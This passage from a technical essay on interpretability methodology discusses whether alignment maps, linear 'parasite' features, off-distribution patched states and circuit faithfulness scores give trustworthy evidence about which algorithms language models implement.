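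| Built-in algorithm | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | Perfect | About 75% |
| And-Or-And | Reversible network | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| And-Or | Linear | About 65% | Perfect |
| And-Or | Reversible network | Perfect | Perfect |

Linear maps identified the built-in algorithm both times, but the two algorithms were indistinguishable under the reversible network. And-Or's variables cannot always be computed from And-Or-And's, because when neither the first nor the third pair matches, both of And-Or-And's variables are false whether or not the second pair matches. To make And-Or fit, the map must use other information about the input that remains in the hidden state.

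The algorithm that copies the first object is an exception. Its IIA on hierarchical equality stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. To check whether the network had lost the information, Sutter and colleagues sampled 1,280,000 random inputs in each of ten repetitions and found no two with the same hidden state.

The map seems to have failed because it was not powerful enough. It could memorise 1,000 swaps, scoring over 99% on them, but when trained on 1,280,000 it scored no more than 55% on those same swaps. The geometry of the third layer suggests why. The network had kept the objects distinct but squeezed together inputs with the same relations, so a map has to magnify tiny differences to tell the objects apart. The closest hidden states that agreed on both relations were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed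 on at least one were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. In the raw inputs, the second distance was only about twice the first.

This failure might be a more useful fact about the network than the existence of the perfect map. But the failure depends on the map's size and the amount of training data, so a larger map might succeed.

### Language models that cannot do the task

For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm based on name order (ABAB or ABBA) on Pythia, a family of open language models. They swapped half of the new coordinates at the middle layer and checked which of the two names the model preferred, so guessing would again give about 50%.

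The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million had not. Using a reversible network as the map, Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with all four models. The alignment was perfect for all four when their weights were random. For the two small models, it was worse after training than before. The researchers suggest that training had concentrated these models' hidden states in a few directions, which made the information harder to extract.

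This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The construction in the proof helps explain how this is possible. In the XOR table, copying v from an input with the same value of v changes nothing, so the network's own answer has to be right. In the proof, every coordinate identifies the whole input, so copying a coordinate from any different input creates a new combination, for which the map can set the output. Only swapping a run with itself tests the network's own answer. A map like this can therefore reach a high IIA even when the network cannot do the task at all.

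Sutter and colleagues tracked IIA throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map reflected what the model had really learned, but they say they cannot justify this formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even this map may have partly learned the task itself.

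Of five other versions of the model, trained from different random starting weights, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but the researchers could not align it even using a non-linear map, perhaps because they had not tuned the search well enough.

In the main experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When the two sets had no names in common, the search found no working map for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. Sutter and colleagues discuss this as a general failure of the map to carry over to new names, but in their detailed results the fully trained model's non-linear map still had perfect IIA on new names, and its linear map did reasonably well. The random network's map therefore probably depended on the particular names used to train it, while the trained network had probably learned to distinguish the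 two orders whatever the names. This difference is one reason to require that maps generalise, but success on new names is weaker evidence about which of several algorithms a trained network uses.

### Putnam's premises compared

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem is in effect a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, although Sutter and colleagues do not relate it to that debate. The two results rest on similar premises but differ in what they cover:

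| | Putnam's theorem about rocks | The theorem about networks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Every ordinary open system | Networks that meet the five assumptions |
| Computations | Every automaton without inputs | Every algorithm for the network's task that fits |
| Why labels never clash | The system never repeats a state | Different inputs produce different hidden states |
| Freedom in the mapping | Any grouping of states with "or" | Any invertible map of each layer |
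| What has to match | One actual run | Every input and every permitted swap |
| Parts | None | A separate coordinate for each variable |

The new result is stronger in the last two rows. Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock would not have followed the automaton's rules under other conditions. The XOR network does give the predicted answer under the other conditions the theorem covers, and anyone can check this by intervening. Chalmers also required a state with separate parts, and here one can set each variable's coordinate without changing the rest.

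Chalmers wanted each part to occupy its own physical region, but a coordinate in the new description can depend on every neuron in the layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions does not determine where the low-level model represents each variable. In the proof's construction, every coordinate records the entire input, so the coordinate assigned to v would serve equally well for any other variable.

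One could object, in line with the robust mapping account, that this excess information makes the mapping illegitimate. That would exclude the map in the general proof. It would less clearly exclude the XOR map, whose first coordinate holds only v, though the serial number in the second coordinate still contains more information than the algorithm needs.

The theorem is narrower than Putnam's. A network that computes XOR does not implement an algorithm for addition, and a rock implements neither. The swaps also use only values that can arise from inputs, and the outputs need to agree only on the top answer, not on the probabilities. The theorem is therefore closest to Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs, that a system with the right behaviour implements any internal organisation that would produce it. Chalmers's input memory had supported that claim only for automata whose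 states have no parts, because the records grew explosively when states had parts. Networks avoid this growth in theory because they run for a fixed number of layers and a single real number can store unlimited information.

### The map does the computing

A natural objection is that the map, not the network, carries out the algorithm. For XOR, whoever draws up the table has to compute v for each input, work out what the algorithm would output after each swap, and choose a hidden state that produces this output. The network only gives different inputs different hidden states and turns the chosen state into an answer. The same is true in the general proof, where writing down the map requires working out the algorithm's answer for every combination. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

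The objection must be stated carefully, because every alignment map computes something; even a rotation multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. In ordinary runs, converting to the new coordinates and back changes nothing, and the network produces the answer by itself. The map affects the result only when somebody intervenes. But the results of interventions were supposed to be the evidence that distinguishes an implementation from a mere labelling. If the map could be fitted to produce whatever results were wanted, those results are poor evidence about the network.

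The objection is therefore a reason to limit how much of the computation the map may perform, but it does not determine where the limit should be. Millhouse's simplicity criterion had the same problem.

### A minimal notion of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. They start from the interventionist view that a good causal explanation lets us work out what would happen if things were different and how to control the outcome. They argue that even an implementation with a very strange map is "impeccable" by this standard, because it guarantees complete control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables and lets us change one variable while leaving the others as they were. Someone who wants to reject the strange maps must therefore appeal to something else, such as which states are natural or what they represent.

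They also suggest a more positive reading, in which the proof by Sutter and colleagues could serve as a recipe for controlling a network by means of any suitable algorithm. In several well-known results, researchers infer something about an agent's internal structure from its successful behaviour. In 1970, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually regard such results as informative rather than trivial, even though they also put no limits on the mapping between the agent and the model.

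Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the maps were strikingly hard to find and that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn them, but this is true only of the first-object algorithm. Reversible networks learned maps with nearly perfect IIA for the other two hierarchical equality algorithms and for indirect object identification. The difficulty of finding maps therefore prevents fewer trivial matches than their remark implies.

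Their main reply doesn't depend on it. Like Chalmers, they think a minimal notion of implementation is useful, but they deny that every true implementation claim explains much. They find it hard to see what more we could demand if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one network at one time. But we usually also want to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a strange map is unlikely to help. Schweizer responded to the pail of water example in much the same way.

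This position is consistent, but under the minimal notion, saying that a network implements an algorithm conveys very little. By the third assumption, anyone who can set a hidden state to any vector can make the network give any answer. The control that the theorem guarantees is this same ability, organised under the algorithm's labels. For a network that meets the assumptions, "it implements And-Or" therefore means no more than "it computes this function and has room for And-Or's variables". A researcher who reports an algorithm as a discovery needs a claim that rules out the alternatives, so the discovery must be that the map satisfies some further condition.

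In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) put this in terms of faithfulness instead of implementation. They hold that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of what the network does. This is compatible with the position of Geiger, Harding and Icard, who do not claim that every implementation in their minimal sense gives a good explanation.

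The simplest further condition is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do in practice. Linear maps picked out the built-in algorithm for And-Or-And and And-Or. But this condition assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which some networks do not fit. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, so the same symbol at two positions lies along a single line, and no rotation can give the two positions separate coordinates.

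If a network encodes its variables non-linearly, researchers who insist on linear maps would miss them, but allowing every map would let researchers find any algorithm they looked for. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma". Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model encodes non-linearly, so researchers who use only linear maps may miss few variables in language models.

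## Spurious features found by linear maps

Allowing only linear maps rules out the contrived maps that the non-linear theorem relies on. But even a rotation can make a network appear to use a variable that it ignores, and this can happen with a hidden state of just two numbers.

### A coordinate that nothing uses

Suppose a language model reads "The man next to the counter" and must continue with "is" or "are". Its hidden state is (a, b), where a is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and b is 0 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. No later layer uses a. The model writes "are" if b is greater than ½ and "is" otherwise. So "the man" gives (−1, 0), "the woman" gives (1, 0), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

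Now take "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, and test whether gender controls the verb. Copying a gives (1, 0), and the verb stays singular. But a rotation by 45 degrees offers a different coordinate, the position along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The source is at 1/√2 and the base at −1/√2, so copying this coordinate moves the base by √2 along v:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

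Now b is 1 and the model writes "are", although b was 0 in both sentences. The swap has turned a difference in a into a change in b. A researcher testing the rule "singular verb for men, plural verb for women" would still count this swap as a success. If we copy both coordinates from the source, we get (1, 0) and the effect disappears.

### An illusion in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. It requires a *causally disconnected* direction, along which the hidden states for the inputs differ without affecting the output, and a *dormant* direction, along which they hardly differ but a change would affect the output. They prove that the effect is largest when the patch combines the two directions in equal parts, as the diagonal does.

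Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal normally passes through h₃, while h₁ has no effect and h₂ is always 0. Patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching h₃ would give.

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Attention heads move information between words, and earlier research had found that certain heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second. These heads add the result to the residual stream, the running total of every component's output. Heads in later layers use this result to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8 sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute little. An MLP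 expands the hidden state into a longer list of activations, then compresses that list. In this MLP, a matrix compresses 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are causally disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream to represent the order of the names. The model normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. The middle column below shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log of this ratio. A value above 100% means that the model, on average, gave the wrong name the higher probability.

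| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so for the fifth row the researchers removed whatever the three main name-copying heads do not use to decide where to look.)

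The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. Replacing the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP had the same problem as the single MLP direction. Patching it removed 62% of the preference for the right name, but only 17% when the researchers patched the disconnected and connected parts as separate dimensions.

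As a check, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the activations of an MLP with random weights. They patched along this direction and added only the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This had a larger effect than patching along the direction in the trained MLP. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must depend on where the MLP is in the network. They argue that a direction like this probably exists in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

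Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along one of them could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but not when the direction's disconnected part was removed. This helps explain why ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The researchers showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction that relies heavily on its disconnected part. Such an edit can still be good, since it is meant to change how the model works, but its success does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

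### Is it really an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these are simply discoveries about how networks represent things. Their main argument is that hidden states vary along whatever directions the inputs and earlier layers produce, which can include directions that later layers ignore. In the toy network, for example, every natural hidden state lies along (1, 0, 1), although h₁ has no effect. A genuine representation can therefore have a disconnected part, and removing that part can weaken the patch.

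Applying the test to h₃ itself shows that it can reject a good direction. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

This calculation is not quite right because its vector is shorter than one. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the vector spans, which requires first scaling the vector to length one. Wu and colleagues mention this scaling and think it would make the loss larger, but with it the patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ passes. The diagonal of h₁ and h₂ also passes, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, and patching along (0, 2, 1) replaces that sum completely, whatever the starting direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the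 test is good. The geometric point does not depend on this example and still seems right.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Their own search reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the share of preference removed can be misleading, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference without changing any answer. That is true, but GPT-2's preference is normally much stronger. Reducing odds of 33 to 1 by 46.7% on the log scale leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change for one of several components that contribute to the answer.

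Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The matching algorithm only returns the source's answer, and a direction fitted to one pair would probably not work for others.

Both sides find the order of the names in the residual stream, and both note that the diagonal of the toy network can play the role of h₃ in rotated coordinates. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that one network can have several correct abstractions. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, though these components seem to do different jobs. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation and that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think it unlikely that this happens in every MLP where such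 a direction exists.

The disagreement is partly about what the patch is supposed to show. If the claim is only that moving the MLP's activations along this direction can influence GPT-2's answer, there is no illusion. One could also claim that GPT-2 ordinarily gets the order of the names from this MLP. The patch's loss of effect without the disconnected part does not refute that claim, for the reason Wu and colleagues give. But the claim is hard to believe, because replacing the whole MLP did not help the wrong name at all, and the patch worked just as well with a random MLP.

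Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where a patch cannot bypass the signal it is meant to replace. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that share little information, so that one can combine their values freely. This second precaution would exclude the diagonal in the gender example. For singular subjects, the rotated coordinates a + b and b − a both reveal the gender, so they share all their information. Searching in the residual stream is not enough by itself, because later researchers found spurious features there too.

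### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader class of spurious matches. A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs into two classes, such as masculine and feminine subjects. A *steering direction* controls some output, such as whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it links a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the network uses the two independently.

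The gender example is a small version of theirs, in which they add one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron records gender and has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one, but an alignment map can use the neuron to control verbs. Unlike the directions in the GPT-2 illusion, a parasite's discriminative direction doesn't have to be disconnected, because the network may use it for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The steering direction doesn't have to be dormant either, since verbs vary between singular and plural in ordinary text.

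Linear maps make parasites easier to create than rotations do. A rotation has to use the same direction for reading the source and for changing the base. A general linear map can use different ones. Take the map φ(a, b) = (a, b − ka), where k is any number. Copying the first new coordinate from the source and converting back gives

a_new = a_source

b_new = b_base + k(a_source − a_base)

So the map reads a and adds k times the difference to b. If the verb became plural only when b exceeded 5, the diagonal would fail, because it raises b by 1. This map would succeed with k = 3, which raises b by 6.

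The theorem of Sutter and colleagues says when a suitable k exists. It assumes:

- A discriminative direction with a threshold d. All hidden states of one class lie above d along it, and all those of the other class lie below −d.
- A steering direction with a threshold t. States above t along it produce one output, and states below −t produce the other.
- Enough separation. The two directions are not parallel, and G/S > (M + t)/(2d).

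In the last condition, S is the largest difference between two states of the same class along the discriminative direction. M is the largest distance of any ordinary state from zero along the steering direction, and G is the smallest distance from any ordinary state to a steering threshold.

The inequality comes from two requirements. If the source and base are in different classes, they differ by more than 2d, and the push must carry even the most distant state past the threshold, which it does if 2dk is at least M + t. If they are in the same class, they differ by at most S, and the push must not carry any state across a threshold, so kS must be less than G. In the gender example, suppose that a varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men. With only singular subjects, d = 0.9, S = 0.2, t = ½, M = 0 and G = ½, so any k between about 0.28 and 2.5 works.

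Like the non-linear theorem, this theorem requires the network to solve the task, although its statement omits this condition. Patching "The woman" with itself still produces "is", whereas the gender rule predicts "are". The theorem therefore applies to tasks the network can do, such as addition, but strictly speaking not to the gender rule.

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. Because a rotation cannot amplify the push, d has to be greater than M + t, and the states within each class have to vary little along both directions. The opening example meets these conditions. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them repairs it.)

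### Gender, verbs and carrying

Sutter and colleagues looked for spurious features in practice using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each one rotates the hidden state, then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. They searched in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues had recommended.

Their first task was the nonsensical gender rule, under which the verb's number should change when the subjects' genders differ and stay the same when they match. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences for pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, and tested them on 50 new pairs. The maps had strong effects in many layers, while pure rotations had weaker and less consistent ones.

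Whether the more flexible map had a larger effect than a rotation depended on the model. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. But in GPT-2 Medium, a rotation reached about 13 and the more flexible map about 12, so restricting the search to rotations would not have prevented a spurious result in that model.

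Nobody would believe that a competent language model chooses verbs by gender, so this spurious feature is harmless. The second task is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the variable it tests. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. A published benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that the model adds the units, adds the tens, and keeps a variable for whether to carry one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

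Rotations did not find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map did, with high accuracy on new problems. At layer 20, Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same swap change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and the accuracy was always at least 96.6%. No method of addition has a carry worth seven. These results show that the test would probably have succeeded whether or not the model had a carry variable worth ten, but they do not prove that it lacks one.

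They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas it averaged 99.12% when they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead. If the digits are random, 45% of additions need a carry, so a model that stopped carrying would get only about 55% right. The model clearly doesn't need the subspace for addition. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use it, because later components can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Sutter and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the model stores a carry variable non-linearly.

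A third task suggests that spurious features can still work on words outside the training data. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The map learned to control this judgement through the sentence's topic (food or entertainment) instead of its adjectives. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37. Topic did not fully explain the map's effect, since swaps between two sentences on the same topic also shifted the odds by a factor of about four.

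### A picture of the plane

The linear part of the map acts on only two coordinates, so the effect of moving a prompt can be plotted across the whole plane. Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen prompts to points throughout the plane and recorded how the output changed.

Problems with and without a carry form two separate clusters, but both lie in a region where the answer does not change. Changing the answer by ten requires moving away from both clusters, at right angles to the line between them. The opening example has the same layout, since its clusters are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the verb changes only if one moves upwards. The gender rule in pythia-1b produced a similar layout.

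A comparison plot shows ordinary number agreement, which pythia-1b does perform. Singular and plural sentences each lie in the region that produces the matching verb form, so moving a prompt from one cluster to the other changes the verb. This difference seems more informative than the right angle, because a linear map can change the angle between two directions by stretching a coordinate.

This diagnosis is limited because it relies on a comparison with one genuine feature and shows only the plane that the map selected. Both clusters could also lie in a region of no change if two real signals normally cancel out, a possibility that Makelov and colleagues acknowledged for the MLP.

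There is also no exact definition of when a network uses two directions independently. Sutter and colleagues think it is generally sufficient that the directions concern unrelated things, such as gender and verb number, or that moving along one does not affect the threshold on the other. Carrying and the tens digit are related, so the first condition does not apply to addition. The case against the carry variable therefore depends on the layout of the plane, the success with other numbers and the small effect of removing the subspace. Together these make a good case, though none would settle it alone.

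### Hidden states that no input produces

No sentence produces the patched state (0, 1) in the opening example, because a is always −1 or 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies such states and when they matter.

Swaps that take hidden states outside their natural region are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some swaps will leave the natural region unless it is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. They also found departures in all three of the common methods they measured, including a version of distributed alignment search.

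A departure is harmless to many claims if no later computation depends on it. For example, changing a from −1 to 0 is harmless because a has no effect. An unusual combination of two values is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of one of them and that sign stays the same. But a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters for claims about that layer.

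Other departures activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four hidden values and three ReLU units that outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive. One unit, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), is 0 for every natural state of class A or class B. A common way to turn a B state into an A state is to add the average A state minus the average B state. This turns the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A". The other two units are still 0, so this output comes entirely from the unit that never contributes to a natural "A".

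They suggest moving a patched state back to the nearest mixture of natural A states, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score then drops to 0 and the network no longer answers "A", which they take to confirm that the departure from natural states caused the effect. However, the new point is halfway between two natural A states and no input produces it, so this remedy does not fully return the network to its natural behaviour.

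A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", to the network. Its score is the value of the normally inactive unit plus a context value minus 1. The context value has to exceed 1.25 for the network to answer "C" on natural states, but 0.75 is enough on the patched state. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts with low values would miss this effect.

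Checking whether patched states look natural will not catch every parasite. With the linear map from the gender example and k = ½, patching "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 1), which is exactly the hidden state for "the women". That state is natural, but the patch should not produce it, because both original subjects are singular. Sutter and colleagues note that, more generally, the network may reach a parasite's patched states naturally from other inputs.

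Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training the map. For each swap, the penalty grows with the patched state's distance from the average of natural hidden states that have the intended variable values. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone cut one measure of departure from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting maps also worked better on classes absent from the training data. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures reduce but do not eliminate the risk of hidden pathways.

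The penalty might help more directly against spurious features like the one in the gender example. After the swap, the state for "the man" is supposed to resemble the states for sentences with feminine subjects. If all the sentences are singular, the average of those states is (1, 0), from which the model writes "is". The penalty would therefore pull the patched state away from any point where the model writes "are".

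## Circuits and faithfulness scores

Distributed alignment search tests one or two intermediate values at a time, usually at a single layer. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers more often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce that behaviour. To test a circuit, they ablate the rest of the network by replacing its activations with uninformative values, then compare the output with the intact network's. They call the circuit faithful if the two outputs are close.

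An algorithm specifies which step each part performs, as well as which parts are involved. Ablation scores test only the choice of parts, so researchers need other evidence for the steps.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example is a circuit for indirect object identification that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They proposed that it uses this algorithm:

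1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this result to shift the attention of the "name-mover" heads away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative" heads have the opposite effect and make the right name less likely.

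Separate experiments provided evidence for these roles. For instance, when the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the five words the head's output promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the activation of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three different names. The average keeps the information that a name comes next but not which name it should be. They left the MLPs running normally. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute.

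Their three criteria use F(C), the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact. The logit difference is the logarithm of the right name's probability divided by the wrong name's. M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of components K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in C.
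- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The whole model had F(M) = 3.56, and the circuit differed from this by 0.46. Since 0.46 is 13% of 3.56, Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A completeness test can detect duplicate circuits that an explanation omits. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either works. An explanation consisting of C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But if we remove C₁ from both the explanation and the network, the explanation has nothing left while the network still succeeds, so the explanation is incomplete.

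The name circuit failed the strictest version of this test, which searches for the worst-case sets K because there are too many to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but the search found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

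Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse explanation. A simpler circuit, without the negative heads and some others, differed from the model by only 0.1, or about 3%, but it was easier to show that this circuit was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the algorithm to predict mistakes. They added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the claim that the model detects repeated names. But the algorithm as written has no name left to output here, and the model was still right 77% of the time, so the second step cannot fully describe what the model does.

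Definitions have changed since 2022. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula that is now common, in which m is the average of some measure of the output and ∅ means that everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1. "Completeness" now often means only that removing the whole circuit should do as much harm as ablating everything. This is the K = C case of the older criterion, so it leaves out the sets K on which the name circuit did worst.

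### Choices in the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher must make before computing a score:

| Choice | Some options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, learned features |
| What to ablate | Components (nodes), connections (edges), or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the value from another input |
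| Word positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a run on an altered input |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then tested the name circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections but had ablated whole components. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one receives. The scores were substantially higher when Miller and colleagues ablated connections. The median score was well over 100% when they also took into account the specified word positions, which is the test that best represents the original hypothesis.

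The score also fell when the researchers ablated at every word position instead of respecting the positions in the circuit. Using values from a single other sentence gave lower scores than using averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for components. The score rose with the number of sentences in the average.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores for the same circuit. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model gives the two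 names nearly equal logits, making the denominator close to zero.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit is a set of connections, for example, the test should ablate connections. But the replacement value partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. When activations are replaced with their averages over sentences that contain names, the circuit only has to predict *which* name comes next, whereas with zeros it also has to predict that the next word is a name. In a small network compiled from a known program, one connection was necessary under zero ablation but not when the replacement value came from another input.

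The choice of ablation can have a large effect, as Miller and colleagues found with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was zero because the replacement supplied evidence for a wrong answer. A faithfulness score therefore has little meaning without a description of the ablation.

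### Scores above 100%

A circuit scores above 100% if it favours the right answer more strongly than the whole network does. This is possible because some components work against the right answer. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.44. The whole network then has a logit difference of 3.56, but a circuit without the negative heads has 5, so it scores 140%.

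*Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains the high scores of its own circuits the same way. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case, a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48. Scores can also be negative. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 name circuit scored 0.07 on sentences about two people, the kind used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences about three.

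A score of 140% is no better than one of 60%, since both circuits differ from the network by the same amount, but researchers do not always treat them alike. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the network's performance, and reports any excess over 100% as overshoot. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common ways to combine the scores of circuits of different sizes: the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards overshoot, and the area between that curve and 100%, which penalises it.

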